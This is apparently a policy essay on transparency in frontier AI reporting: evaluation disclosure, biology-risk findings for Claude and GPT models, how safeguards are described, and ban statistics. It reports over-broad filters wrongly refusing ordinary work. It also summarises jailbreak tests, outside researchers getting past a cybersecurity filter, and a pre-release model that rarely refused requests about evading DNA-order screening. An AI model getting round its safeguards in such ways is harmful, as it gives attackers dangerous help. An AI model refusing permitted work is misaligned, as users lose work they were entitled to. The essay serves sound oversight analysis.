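Under Measure 7.3, the company reports all the evaluation results relevant to understanding the risk, along with what the tasks were, how it ran and scored the tests, and how it elicited the model's abilities. It compares the scores across model versions and test settings, and with human baselines where these apply. It also describes the access and resources that its own and any outside testers had. The measure also covers safeguards and their limitations.

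The most unusual requirement in Measure 7.3 is for at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, and the AI Office can ask for more. Reading raw outputs is the easiest way to discover that a model failed because its software tools crashed or because the grader misread a correct answer. Five random samples have a 97 per cent chance of including such a fault if it affected half the attempts, but only a 23 per cent chance if it affected one in twenty. Random selection matters because a company that picked its own samples could leave out the faulty attempts.

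Measure 7.4 requires developers to provide any available reports from independent evaluators and outside security reviewers, as far as confidentiality permits. A company that used no independent evaluator must explain why it didn't have to. The actual report is better than the developer's summary of it. In its September card for Mythos 5.1, Anthropic wrote that testing by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, had produced findings "consistent with" its own assessment of the risk. Readers can't judge how strongly those findings support the assessment without knowing what METR tested and what it could have found.

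This leaves the public at a disadvantage, because companies send the report to the AI Office but commit to publishing only summarised versions, and only "as necessary". A summary could leave out the number of attempts, the elicitation effort and the conditions under which the company's case would no longer hold, even though these details would be little help to someone making a weapon.

### Two standards for public reports

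In August 2025, Tegan McCaslin and colleagues proposed STREAM, a reporting standard for public documents. They consulted 23 experts from governments, universities, civil society and AI companies. The first version is limited to tests of chemical and biological risks, mainly benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. STREAM covers the threat that a test is relevant to, how the testers built and graded it, how they elicited the model's abilities, how well the model and people did, and how the company interpreted the results. It comes with a three-page template.

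STREAM and the Model Report call for much of the same information, so a company that has written a report for one has done much of the work for the other. STREAM focuses on reporting a test well enough for an outside expert to judge its rigour, while the Code covers the decision to proceed in more detail, including the safety margins and how the company reached that decision. The Code also gives a regulator access to raw outputs, so that the regulator need not rely on the company's description of them.

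Evaluation Cards address a different problem, that results for one model are scattered across websites, papers and company posts in incompatible formats. *AI Transparency Atlas* (Mamirov, Azmain and Wang, 2025) found 947 different section names in the documentation of five frontier models and 100 others. Usage information alone appeared under 97 of them. In *Evaluation Cards*, Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) describe a system they built to collect published results automatically and put them into a common format. The system grew out of a review of 52 papers on evaluation practice, from which they derived a framework covering how tests are designed, prepared, run and maintained, and how their results are reported.

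The system gives each score a path showing where it came from. For example, GPT-5 is reported to have scored 0.994 on "MATH", and the path shows that this is its accuracy on the advanced part of a particular version of that test, as measured by one outside organisation. The system also flags missing settings, incomplete documentation, results from a single source, and scores that differ too much between sources.

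Reuel and colleagues examined about 102,000 benchmark results for 5,816 models. In 96.5 per cent of cases, at least one piece of basic information needed to repeat the test was missing. Where they could compare a developer's report with an outsider's on the same test, the outsiders provided 16.6 per cent of this information and the developers provided none. For 98.2 per cent of the pairs of model and benchmark, only one party had reported a result. In the few cases where several organisations had reported results, their scores differed by more than 5 per cent about half the time.

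Many of these benchmarks concern mathematics or programming, so the figures do not measure how well companies document their tests for biological weapons. But if organisations often disagree about an uncontroversial maths score, it would be unwise to accept a single company's figure for a more difficult test. The cards are acceptable even when partly empty, and they leave some decisions, such as what the testers planned before they started, to separate records. That suits a system meant to cover thousands of models, but a reader checking one claim about catastrophic risk needs more information than the cards provide. Reuel and colleagues judge that STREAM only partly covers what a reporting framework should contain and lacks the data on individual test runs that their system includes. The two would work well together if developers used STREAM to present their argument and the cards to report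 the numbers.

### The biology finding for Mythos 5.2

In November 2026 Anthropic concluded that Claude Mythos 5.2 had not reached CB-2, its threshold for models that could replace or greatly speed up the rare experts able to make a new chemical or biological weapon. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that Fable is the same underlying model, so the finding covers what both could do without safeguards.

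The main evidence that Mowshowitz quotes from the card is an exercise in which teams had 16 hours to work on a difficult scientific problem with the model's help. One problem involved bacteriophages (viruses that infect bacteria) and the other involved rare-earth elements, with 16 people taking part in each. These look like harmless stand-ins for weapons work, so the conclusion depends on how closely the skills they require match those needed for weapons. A specialist could judge that, especially with the task descriptions.

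Anthropic rightly disclosed that teams in the exercise ran into significant operational problems, which it attributed at least partly to their products and tools, and not necessarily to the model. A state laboratory could spend months fixing its tools, so the exercise may have understated what the model could contribute.

The results are mixed. Graders estimated that reproducing the teams' reports without the model would have taken 15 working days, compared with 8.4 days for reports written with Claude Opus 5.5. Sixteen hours is about two working days, so the model seems to have made the teams roughly seven times faster. But no report has yet scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and Anthropic found persistent failures of judgement, such as overestimating how novel a minor variation was. These results can be reconciled, since producing an unworkable plan quickly isn't much help. Still,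 the threshold concerns speeding up experts, and the conclusion depends on giving feasibility more weight than speed.

The human comparison rests on the participants' own estimates. Thirteen of the 16 people in the bacteriophage exercise, and 14 of 16 in the other, said they could not have finished in the time without the model. People often misjudge what they would have managed under different conditions, so a control group would have provided better evidence. Even if the answers were accurate, 13 out of 16 is compatible with a true rate anywhere from 54 to 96 per cent, and the participants worked in teams, so their answers were not fully independent.

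Mowshowitz agrees with Anthropic that the model is below CB-2. He thinks such decisions rest on a general impression of the evidence and usually turn out well. But he asks what higher number would have crossed the threshold, and doubts that this method would give advance warning of the model that does. Outsiders cannot check how Anthropic gets from a score to a conclusion. They can see that 3 out of 10 is low, but if the next model's best report scores 5, they cannot tell whether Anthropic should reach a different conclusion.

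Critics had made similar points about the previous model. MCNAIR's *Review of the CB Risk Determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, posted on the forum LessWrong, objected to the small number of experts, the possibility of weak elicitation and the lack of a third-party check. It also noted that the newest automated test for the threshold appeared to be an RNA-design task from May, over three months and several models earlier. The November exercise did not resolve the concern about the small number of experts. METR tested a version of Mythos 5.2, but the findings Mowshowitz quotes concern the model's ability to do AI research.

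### The biology finding for GPT-6.2 Astra

OpenAI rated GPT-6.2 Astra "High" for biology and chemistry, which in the 2025 version of its framework meant that a model could help people with basic training make known threats. Few readers will suspect OpenAI of exaggerating this risk, since the rating obliges it to apply stronger safeguards. The implicit claim that the model is below "Critical" is more important to check. A model reached that level if it could enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or could itself complete the whole process of making one without human help.

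OpenAI lists the tests for "High" and "Critical" under separate headings in the card, with a third heading for "additional informational assessments". This makes the argument easier to follow than a single list of scores would. Several of the tests that Turner describes clearly relate to the "Critical" level. Sequitur Research ran one in which the model had to modify the DNA of three harmless organisms in a simulated laboratory and plan how to check the results. In another, EUREKA-Bench, the model had to invent methods for predicting things such as enzyme function, and was scored separately on accuracy and novelty.

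OpenAI says it uses EUREKA-Bench because open-ended creativity could lead to dangerous research that is hard to anticipate. That is plausible, but such creativity is a long way from producing a weapon. The simulated laboratory is closer, although simulations leave out much of what goes wrong in real ones. OpenAI calls its own two tests exploratory, which is fair for Bio-Probe because it has only 21 results. If each result were simply right or wrong, coin flips would give 14 or more right answers about 9 per cent of the time. The test can therefore reveal little besides a very large improvement in the model's scientific judgement.

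The scores for Astra are easier to check than Anthropic's because an outside organisation, SecureBio, published its own. SecureBio tested versions of the model with and without safeguards, chose its own methods, and explained which versions it used and when it received them. It also disclosed that its scores leave out refused questions. It found that Astra had improved by about three points on each of two virology tests and slightly on a test about human pathogens, but had got worse at molecular biology and on highly specialised questions. SecureBio concluded that there had been no distinct step change. The version without safeguards scored between 78 and 107 per cent when asked to reproduce published biological AI tools from the papers describing them, in some cases beating the published results.

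None of this shows that the model is below "Critical". A model that scores nearly three times as high as experts on a virology test, and can rebuild specialised scientific software, might be able to help an expert develop something new. OpenAI presumably has reasons for thinking it could not, perhaps to do with laboratory work. Mowshowitz doubts that the model deserves the "Critical" label but is not confident. Outsiders can now check a fair amount about how both companies' models scored, but much less about why the companies judge those scores to be below their risk thresholds.

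### Missing results and changing models

A reader can follow every step of a published claim and still be misled if the company left out results that didn't fit. In the earlier example, the model scored 55 per cent with a margin of error of seven points, which implies a test of about 200 questions. Its true score could still be exactly 60, the threshold. If the company then ran the test five times with fresh questions each time and published only the lowest result, that result would average about 56. Each run would be sound, and the published margin of error would be correct for a single run, but comparing the lowest of five results with the threshold would not be valid.

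Labels can have the same effect. If a company decides which tests count towards a threshold only after seeing the scores, it can move an awkward result to a list of tests that are merely informative. There is no sign that OpenAI did this with its three headings, but readers cannot rule it out. Publishing a dated list of tests and pass marks before testing begins would largely solve the problem. The Code's requirement to report all relevant results also helps, though the company initially decides what is relevant.

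Companies also make mistakes. Later in September 2026, OpenAI revised GPT-6 Astra's scores on HealthBench, a test of answers to medical questions, because it had misconfigured the original evaluation. It recorded the change in a public log. It also said it had updated some alignment tests since the card came out, and reported the model's results on the new versions separately. Without such a log, anyone comparing old and new scores might mistake a change in the test for a change in the model.

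The model can also change between the test and the release. SecureBio received GPT-6.2 Astra on 26 October, three weeks before the launch. With OpenAI's external filters switched off, this early version refused only 2.1 per cent of requests in a test about evading the checks that DNA manufacturers run on orders. SecureBio reported the problem on 30 October, and OpenAI supplied an updated version that refused every request. A fair card would have needed to give both figures, because the first alone would have misrepresented the released model and the second alone would have hidden how recently the problem existed. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report*, on an earlier model, described the version tested as a "representative launch candidate". That tells readers the tested and released versions were similar, but someone still has to vouch for how similar they were.

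If the tested model differs from the released one, whether that matters depends on which is more capable. METR tested an early version of Mythos 5.2 that was better at AI research than the one Anthropic released. METR thought that version was unlikely to be able to fully automate Anthropic's AI research, and this conclusion applies even more strongly to the weaker released model. Evidence that a stronger model is dangerous is harder to apply to a weaker one. In criticizing Anthropic, Mowshowitz cited an estimated 1.88-fold speed-up, but that estimate was for a more advanced internal model. His argument depends on his claim that the two models are reasonably close in ability.

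Outsiders who try to repeat a test after release may get answers from more than one model. Help Net Security reported that when Fable 5.2 blocks a biology request, Anthropic answers it with an older model, Claude Opus 5. A researcher who put virology questions to Fable and overlooked this would measure a mixture of the two models. Testing Mythos instead would avoid the problem, but Anthropic decides who has access to it.

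## Describing mitigations without weakening them

The filter that sends Fable's biology questions to an older model is a mitigation, one of several measures that limit which of a model's abilities the public can use. A company that releases a model with dangerous abilities relies on these measures, so anyone judging the release needs to know how well they work. But a description detailed enough to judge a safeguard by might also help someone get past it, which *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) calls the transparency-security trade-off. The trade-off is narrower than it first appears, because readers can mostly judge a safeguard by its results, without the details of how it works that attackers mostly need.

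### How the main safeguards work

Developers can remove dangerous material from the training data so that the model never learns it. The best evidence that this works is a comparison between two models that differ only in whether their training data was filtered. In its June card for Fable 5, Anthropic writes only that it used several cleaning and filtering methods, including removing duplicates. Readers cannot tell from this whether Anthropic removed papers on virology, for example.

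Filtering also has to be very thorough. In *Position*, a paper on child safety, Kale, Portnoff and colleagues (2026) tested this with a harmless stand-in. They trained small image generators on black-haired people without glasses and on other people with glasses, then checked whether the models could draw black-haired people wearing glasses. With only 64 pictures of glasses in the training set, a model produced the missing combination about one time in ten, and with 250, about one time in four. Nobody knows how far this result carries over to large models.

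Refusal training teaches the model to decline harmful requests. The evidence for it is the share of harmful requests the model declines and the share of acceptable ones it wrongly declines. In Anthropic's tests, Mythos 5 responded harmlessly to about 97 per cent of harmful requests and refused 0.03 per cent of sensitive but acceptable ones. Each test was a single question, which is easier to handle than a persistent user. Refusal training also offers little protection once a company publishes a model's weights, because users can easily reverse it, as Kale and colleagues note.

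Filters are separate programs that check requests, answers or the model's internal activity. Fable 5's cybersecurity filter uses a probe to screen the model's internal activity in all traffic and passes anything suspicious to a second model, which helps decide whether to block the conversation. The filter flagged 407 of 410 attempts to write attacks on known flaws in part of the Chrome browser. The flag came after an average of 27 turns, and readers would want to know how much of the attack the model had written by then. The attempts came from a standard benchmark, so the result measures how well the filter recognises hacking but doesn't show how well it resists someone trying to fool it.

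Account monitoring looks for patterns of misuse across many conversations, often after the misuse has happened. A company could test it by planting accounts that imitate attackers, then report how many were caught and how quickly. Speed matters because the company cannot take back answers an attacker has already received.

Vetted access limits who can use the model at all. To judge this mitigation, a reader needs to know who qualifies and how the company checks. The checking mattered in June 2026, when the US government ordered Anthropic to deny foreign nationals access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company had no reliable way to verify nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone.

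### Naming a safeguard and measuring it

When a company writes "We filter dangerous requests," the public can hold it to that statement if it later quietly drops the filter. But to judge whether the filter works, readers also need to know how often attacks succeed with and without it.

Anthropic built an automated attacker to try to get several models to do short hacking tasks. It completed 73 per cent of the tasks with Opus 4.7 and 57 per cent with Opus 4.8, both with their usual safeguards, but only 5 per cent with Fable 5. The models differed as well as the safeguards, so testing Fable's underlying model with and without the filter would have been a cleaner comparison. But Anthropic had chosen tasks that older models could usually do, so Fable is unlikely to have failed for lack of ability.

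Human attackers find weaknesses that automated ones miss, but their results depend on their skill and time. Fable's card reports this kind of testing well. A public competition drew about 100,000 attempts, which Anthropic equates to roughly 1,000 hours. Nobody found a universal jailbreak, a technique that unlocks most or all of the dangerous tasks, but two techniques each worked on a single task. Anthropic also noted that the competitors attacked an older model with similar safeguards and lacked some freedoms a real attacker would have.

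The UK AI Security Institute got further, finding a technique within a few hours that drew out answers to single questions about offensive hacking. After about two more days, its testers could sometimes get several steps of an attack, but not reliably a complete one. The institute warned against using these times to compare Fable with other models, because it had to adapt its methods to a new kind of test. Another outside tester tried 30 publicly known jailbreaks, and Fable complied with none of the harmful requests. If Anthropic had published only that result, the filter would have looked close to perfect. In a later statement, Anthropic cited "thousands of hours" of such testing in total, which is less informative than what each group managed in the time it had.

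Filters cause false refusals, and can cause many of them even when the error rate is low. Suppose that a million requests include 100 dangerous ones, and that a filter blocks 95 of these and 0.5 per cent of the rest. It will block about 5,000 harmless requests, which make up 98 per cent of everything it blocks.

Fable's card listed a wrongful refusal rate of 0.01 per cent for customers using the programming interface, but Anthropic says many users complained that the safeguards were too broad. The test probably missed the problem because it used sensitive-sounding questions from 16 policy areas, while the complaints came from people doing ordinary work. Anthropic says it knowingly launched with a very broad biology filter because the alternative was delaying the model by weeks or months. It later rewrote the filter's rules to let more harmless work through.

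The government's order in June followed a report by Amazon researchers who had got past Fable's cybersecurity safeguards. Anthropic trained a new filter and announced that it blocked the reported technique in over 99 per cent of cases. The company also said the filter would flag harmless coding requests more often, but did not say how much more often. A programmer choosing a model needs that number, and publishing it seems unlikely to help an attacker.

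A company should also state the residual risk, because even excellent measurements of a safeguard leave out dangers it was never meant to stop. Anthropic did this for biology when it wrote that a sophisticated state making a determined attempt could have "a significant chance" of reaching Mythos 5's unprotected abilities, for instance by stealing the weights. It judged the risk of catastrophe from new chemical or biological weapons to be low, but higher than for any earlier model, and said it was very uncertain. Readers could not have learned about the risk of theft from statistics on the filter, since a thief can run the model without it. Disclosing that risk gave attackers little help, because states already know they can steal weights.

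### What would help an attacker

Developers can judge whether a detail is dangerous by asking what an attacker would do differently after reading it. In *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026) distinguish training that shapes a model's behaviour from safeguards that catch violations. They think descriptions of the training will rarely reveal a specific weakness, while details of a particular monitor or filter might. Their paper is about models that companies use internally, but the distinction applies equally to released ones.

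*Blueprints of Trust* (2025) recommends publishing a system's design, the evaluation methods and the general hazards, while sharing test prompts, filter thresholds and working bypasses only through trusted channels. This seems about right. An attacker who knows the exact score at which a filter blocks a request can adjust the request to fall just below it. Publishing that 5 per cent of attacks succeed reveals only roughly how hard the job is, which attackers could find out by trying. If a company worries that publishing a high success rate would attract attackers, it should probably improve the filter before releasing the model.

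The same paper supports its advice with the history of open-source software. Critics once argued that publishing code would help attackers, but outside scrutiny exposed flaws and sped up fixes. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) likewise draws on computer security to conclude that "security through obscurity" will not work for AI.

The analogy with open source software is limited because, as Anthropic points out, software flaws are generally easier to find and patch than jailbreaks. A good patch fixes one flaw without affecting the rest of the program, whereas Anthropic's fix for the Amazon technique also caused more innocent requests to be blocked. A developer that has published its weights cannot patch other people's copies. So the history of open source is a much stronger argument for openness about design and results than for publishing a bypass that still works.

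Some details are safe to publish later, and some were probably safe to publish from the start. Anthropic released Fable 5 in June without explaining how it decides which cybersecurity requests to allow, monitor or block. Sean Mitchell (2026) reported in *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks* that it published this explanation in July. The safeguards had changed in the meantime, but the delay may have been due more to time and habit than to security.

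Anthropic's short-lived hidden safeguard against building rival models raised a different problem, because users would not have known when it was active. Willison (2026), in *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know*, quoted the company's reasoning that the safeguard would avoid helping the people most willing to break the company's terms. People can't look for a way around a safeguard they haven't noticed. But an honest researcher might have published conclusions about the model's abilities without realising that Anthropic had weakened its answers.

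### Trade secrets, confidential testers and embarrassment

Protecting trade secrets justifies less secrecy about safeguards than about the model itself. A competitor could use the data and methods behind a good filter but could do little with its error rate. If a competitor copied the filter, the public would be safer, although companies that expect to be copied may spend less on building good filters.

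Protecting other people's confidentiality also justifies withholding only some details. Anthropic may have had a good reason not to name the tester that tried the 30 known jailbreaks, but it could still have said how long the tester worked and what expertise it had. Test data may include customers' real conversations, which a company should keep private, but it can publish an error rate calculated from them without exposing anyone.

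Charnock, Moreno and colleagues acknowledge that developers may also be reluctant to share test results that make their safeguards look inadequate. Embarrassment is a poor reason to withhold those results, since they matter most to the people at risk. A better argument, which they also report, is that pressure to publish might discourage companies from examining their own practices closely. Letting outsiders review early findings in confidence would reduce that pressure. The case for keeping final results secret is weaker, because a company that stopped testing its filter would have to publish a card with an obvious gap.

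### Child safety

Kale and colleagues describe a harder case, the use of image generators to make child sexual abuse material. Model cards that describe the safeguards against this can help honest people choose well-protected models, but they can also help offenders find unprotected ones.

Few developers currently describe their mitigations in public. Kale and colleagues examined the public documents for 14 widely used image and video generators. Five had no card, and among the nine that did, only the cards for OpenAI's two Sora models discussed child safety and abuse material. The researchers stress that a model with no documented safeguards may still have some.

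Developers who say nothing about their safeguards probably hurt honest users more than they hinder offenders. A school choosing an image generator cannot test whether it will produce this material, because generating it is illegal in the United States even for research. Developers face the same law, so they test with substitute subjects or not at all, and the usual before-and-after measurements do not exist. Offenders ignore the law and work together to defeat safeguards, so they can find the weak models without reading model cards.

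A model card that states that a model has no safeguards would save attackers some effort. Kale and colleagues observe that disclosing safeguards is only effective if a model cannot be released without them. If every model had to meet a minimum standard before release, its card could confirm that it did, and the cards would no longer show attackers which models are easy targets.

Most of this material comes from open-source models, which people can run without a company's filters, so for those models it matters more whether the developer removed abuse images from the training data. Kale and colleagues want the law to make developers say whether they did, and a yes or no would give offenders little help. They also warn that, without clear standards, companies may respond with statements too vague to be useful, so the rule would have to specify what counts as filtering the training data.

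### Different versions for different readers

*Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) sets out three levels at which a developer can disclose unpublished information to outside evaluators. At the lowest level, evaluators get a list of the safeguards, the kinds of incident the company tracks and the known vulnerabilities. At the middle level, they also learn how the filters are built, where their thresholds lie and how well they perform. At the highest level, they can test the filters directly and see the data used for safety training. To limit leaks, the company can give evaluators temporary accounts, show them only what their work requires, and log what they do.

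These levels set cautious limits on sharing performance figures. Anthropic's June card published some of the measurements that the proposal reserves for the middle level, along with an outline of the filter's design, so public summaries can evidently include more than a list of safeguards.

When outside testers see more than the public does, it matters who reports their findings. Anthropic says that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the US Department of Commerce, tested Fable's old and new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". Readers have to take Anthropic's word for what the testers tried. They can judge the British institute's findings much more easily, because the card included them as the institute's own statement, along with the attacks that succeeded.

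A regulator should be able to see everything, but it does not need to keep a copy. A file of filter thresholds and working bypasses would be worth stealing, so it may be safer for officials to inspect the most sensitive parts on the company's premises.

Under the California Legislature's *SB-53 Artificial intelligence models* (2025), a frontier developer may redact the documents the law requires it to publish only where necessary to protect its trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or US national security, or to comply with state or federal law. The developer must "describe the character and justification of the redaction" in any published version, to the extent that the concerns behind the redaction permit, and must keep the unredacted information for five years.

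The Californian rule is stricter than what a company might write for itself. OpenAI's framework, as quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), let the company redact or summarise "where necessary, such as to protect intellectual property or safety". The words "such as" leave room for other reasons, and the passage does not promise readers an explanation. The Californian rule does not permit redactions to avoid embarrassment, or because a tester wants confidentiality, unless that wish falls under one of the listed grounds.

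The rule has two weaknesses. First, nobody has to approve a redaction before the document is published, though the five-year requirement means an investigator could later compare the two versions. Second, the rule covers only redactions, and the law requires only summaries of a developer's risk assessments. A developer could probably leave an awkward detail out of the summary without having to explain the omission.

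### One filter described three ways

Suppose the developer whose model scored 55 per cent adds a filter for dangerous biology requests and describes it differently to the public, vetted researchers and a regulator.

According to the public summary, the filter checks every request and answer. In a test of 2,000 dangerous requests, the model answered 1,400 without the filter and 28 with it. Ten testers, four of them virologists, spent 300 hours trying to get past it and succeeded on 3 of 40 tasks. The filter wrongly blocks 0.8 per cent of ordinary biology questions. The company believes that a skilled attacker with several weeks could still get some help from the model.

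A reader can conclude from this that the filter cuts the share of dangerous requests the model answers from 70 per cent to 1.4 per cent, that casual misuse is difficult, and that a biology teacher will run into the filter about once in 125 questions. The reader can't tell whether the 28 answers that got through were serious.

Vetted researchers receive the results broken down by subject. Of the 2,000 requests, 50 concerned one essential laboratory step, and these accounted for 20 of the 28 failures. The filter misses 40 per cent of requests about that step and only 0.4 per cent of the others. The researchers can conclude that the average is misleading and that the company should fix this weakness before release.

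The regulator also gets the test requests, the exact threshold, the testers' records and access to the filter. Its staff can repeat the test on the filter now in use. They might find that the company relaxed the threshold after launch to reduce complaints, and that the filter now lets 4 per cent of dangerous requests through. Readers of the other two versions could not learn this, because both describe the filter as it was on the day of the test.

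The company could safely disclose more in the public summary. It could report that the filter's worst result in any subject was a 40 per cent failure rate, without naming the subject, and update the 1.4 per cent figure to 4 per cent when the threshold changes. An attacker would learn that a weak spot exists but not where it is, and everyone else would know not to rely on the average.

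## Reporting how usage policies are enforced

A filter can block a dangerous request, but the person who sent it can try again. Enforcing a usage policy means acting against that person, or at least their account. Much of the information the public would want about enforcement does not exist when a model is released, because nobody has misused the model yet.

### From a rule to a ban

Enforcement begins with a rule, such as one against using the model to plan violence. Software then searches for violations. Anthropic's *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026) describes using versions of Claude as classifiers, each of which checks conversations for one kind of violation as they happen. Anthropic also checks uploaded images against databases of known child sexual abuse material by comparing hashes, which are codes computed from the files.

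People may then review the accounts the software flags and decide whether the user broke a rule and how seriously. The company can warn the user, suspend or ban the account, or tell the police if somebody seems to be in danger. A banned user can usually appeal. Under Anthropic's *Safeguards Warnings and Appeals*, users log in with the banned account and fill in a form, and the company's safeguards team can reconsider the case. That team also runs the detection, so the appeal does not go to anyone independent.

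Banning a user is a clearer case of governing, in Lazar's sense, than releasing a model, because the developer writes the rule, decides who broke it and imposes the penalty. The banned user therefore has a strong claim to be told why. Everyone else's claim to information is still based on the risk they bear.

On release day, a developer can publish its rules and describe how it enforces them, including whether a person reviews an account before a ban, what would lead the company to call the police, and how users can appeal. It should also say which products it monitors. For example, Anthropic runs its image matching on its own products, so readers should not assume the same check applies when another company offers Claude. No developer can monitor people who run downloaded weights on their own computers.

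Enforcement numbers and cases only become available after release, so the duty to report them lasts as long as people use the model. Most of this information belongs in regular reports rather than in a system card. But the card for each new model could describe how people misused the previous one, which would help readers judge whether the company had tested for the right dangers.

### Threat reports and ban counts

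Threat reports, one of the two main kinds of information companies publish about enforcement, describe particular cases of misuse. OpenAI has published them since February 2024, and in October 2025 it said it had disrupted more than 40 malicious networks. Anthropic and Google's Threat Intelligence Group publish similar reports. One of Google's, from November 2025, described experimental malware that used the company's Gemini model to rewrite its own code.

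Security teams can use these reports to look for the same methods elsewhere. The reports are weak evidence of how well enforcement works, because the company chooses the cases and can only choose from those it caught.

The other kind of information is statistics. Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026), last updated in July, reports that the company banned 11.4 million accounts in the first half of 2026, almost eight times as many as in the previous six months. The earliest figures in the table below are from Anthropic (2025), published in February of that year. The appeal figures for late 2025 are Anthropic's, as quoted in *Public Data. Public Sources* on No AI Lockout's campaign site.

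| Period | Banned accounts | Appeals | Bans overturned | Share of appeals that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July–December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 1,500 | 4.2% |
| January–June 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 | 1,000 | 2.9% |
| July–December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3.3% |
| January–June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | 10.6% |

The jump in 2026 could mean that Anthropic had more users, more misuse, better detection or a surge in automated sign-ups. The company may also have changed what it counts. In August 2025, Anthropic (2025) described bans as a response to violations of its usage policy. By January 2026, it had added violations of its terms of service and its supported regions policy to the reasons for bans. It may only have been clarifying the wording. Either way, the total does not separate people who tried to plan an attack from people who connected from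 a country where Claude is not available.

Anthropic gives more detail about child safety. In the first half of 2026 it sent 15,079 reports to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, the American clearing house for reports of child sexual abuse material. Of these, 12,614 came from matching hashes against databases of known images, and 2,018 came from a classifier that looks for images not yet in the databases. Another 193 concerned grooming, trafficking and similar dangers. These categories account for 14,825 reports, leaving 254 unexplained. The breakdown is still more informative than the total for bans, because it shows what the company found and how.

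### How the transparency index scores enforcement

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scores AI companies on 100 yes-or-no indicators. Separate indicators cover whether a company discloses the methods it uses to enforce its acceptable use policy and whether it discloses enforcement statistics. A company could not earn the point for methods just by stating that it reserves the right to close accounts.

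Stanford CRFM's *IBM Transparency Report*, the index's record of IBM's answers and scores, shows that IBM scored zero for enforcement statistics, even though its overall score of 95 out of 100 is the highest in the index's history. IBM told the scorers that it does not publish such statistics. It did get the point for enforcement process, with a single sentence about users reporting their own high-risk activity and about suspensions after violations.

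The zero is less damning than it sounds. IBM says that it does not monitor or log customers' inputs to its models or the outputs on its watsonx platform, and it gives the weights away under a licence that does not restrict use, so it may have very few enforcement actions to count. The indicator also measures how open a company is about enforcement rather than how much it enforces, since a company that said it did not enforce its policy at all would have earned the point under the index's rules.

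The index groups these two indicators with three others on usage policies. All 13 companies scored on the two that cover who may use the model and for what. The remaining three points are for the enforcement process, enforcement statistics and differences between regions, so a company's total for the group narrows down what it could have scored on enforcement.

| Company | Points out of three | Score on the two enforcement indicators |
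|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 3 | Both |
| IBM | 2 | Process only |
| AI21 Labs, Amazon, Google, Writer | 2 | At least one |
| Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney, Mistral, OpenAI, xAI | 1 | At most one |
| Meta | 0 | Neither |

At most five of the 13 companies disclosed both how they enforce their rules and how often they do so. OpenAI did not disclose both, although it publishes threat reports.

A company can earn full marks without disclosing much. According to Stanford CRFM's *Anthropic Transparency Report*, Anthropic earned the point for statistics with the three early 2025 figures in the table above. The 2025 edition also replaced earlier indicators on whether companies justify their enforcement decisions and hear appeals, the disclosures that matter most to someone who has just lost an account.

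### Why a count of bans says so little

The number of accounts a company bans is hard to interpret without an estimate of how many broke the rule. A company that bans 1,000 accounts for planning violence has caught half of the violators if there were 2,000, but only 1 per cent if there were 100,000. The count can rise because enforcement improved or because more accounts broke the rule, and it would fall to zero if the company stopped looking for violations.

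The count also does not show mistakes, and false alarms can outnumber real violations in monitoring, as they can in filtering. Suppose 1,000 of 10 million conversations break the rules. A classifier that detects 90 per cent of these violations, and raises a false alarm on 0.1 per cent of the other conversations, makes 900 correct flags and 9,999 false ones. Only about 8 per cent of its flags are correct. For half the flags to be correct, the false alarm rate would have to fall to about one in 11,000.

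Human review helps a great deal. If reviewers confirm 95 per cent of the real violations and 2 per cent of the false alarms, and each conversation comes from a different account, the company bans 855 users who broke the rules and about 200 who did not. It could truthfully announce about 1,055 bans after human review, though almost one in five would be a mistake.

Appeals reveal only some of these mistakes. In the first half of 2026 Anthropic overturned 42,000 bans, or 0.4 per cent of the total, but only about 3.5 per cent of banned users appealed. If the bans they appealed against were typical of all bans, about 1.2 million would have been wrong. They probably weren't typical, because people who know they broke the rules have less reason to appeal, and some of the banned accounts may have belonged to bots. The true number could lie almost anywhere between 42,000 and 1.2 million.

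Anthropic could estimate how often its bans are wrong by having people who did not make the original decisions review a random sample of a few thousand. It could then publish the error rate for each kind of violation. Wrongly banning someone for fraud is a different failure from wrongly banning them for living in an unsupported country, and the error rates are probably very different.

Missed violations are much harder to measure. In the example, the classifier missed 100 violations among the nearly 10 million conversations it did not flag. If auditors read 10,000 of those at random, they would have about a 90 per cent chance of finding no violations. By the rule of three, that result would still be compatible with up to about 3,000 missed violations. A company could have a model read a far larger sample and pass doubtful cases to people, or rely on planted test accounts.

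Developers could easily report other useful figures. The number of active accounts would show what share of accounts were banned. The time between a user's first serious violation and the ban would show how long offenders had to get what they wanted from the model. The number of banned users who came back with a new account would show how well bans keep people out.

### What Europe asks of online platforms

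The European Union already requires some of this from other companies. Its Digital Services Act makes all but the smallest online services that host users' posts report on their content moderation at least once a year. They must count their actions by type of violation and say how many users complained and what happened to the complaints. They must also give indicators of their automated tools' accuracy and possible error rate, the most obvious omission from Anthropic's voluntary page. A service that restricts a user's posts or account must give that user a statement of reasons.

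The Act applies only partly to chatbots. Anthropic's report under it covers May to December 2025 and only those features of its Claude.ai service that fall within the law. The company wrote that the official templates are "not always suitable" for such a service. This is a fair criticism, because users of a social network can see and report a threat that someone posts, while a private conversation with a chatbot has no other users to report it. The company therefore depends almost entirely on its own detection, and the error rates of its classifiers matter more than they would on a social network.

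Social media companies have also developed a better measure than the number of removals. Meta uses random samples to estimate the prevalence of prohibited content on Facebook, meaning the share of all views that go to it. An AI developer could do the same for conversations. Wan and colleagues based their enforcement indicators on social media reporting and cite Meta's reports as an example. However, Meta scored zero on both indicators for its own AI model.

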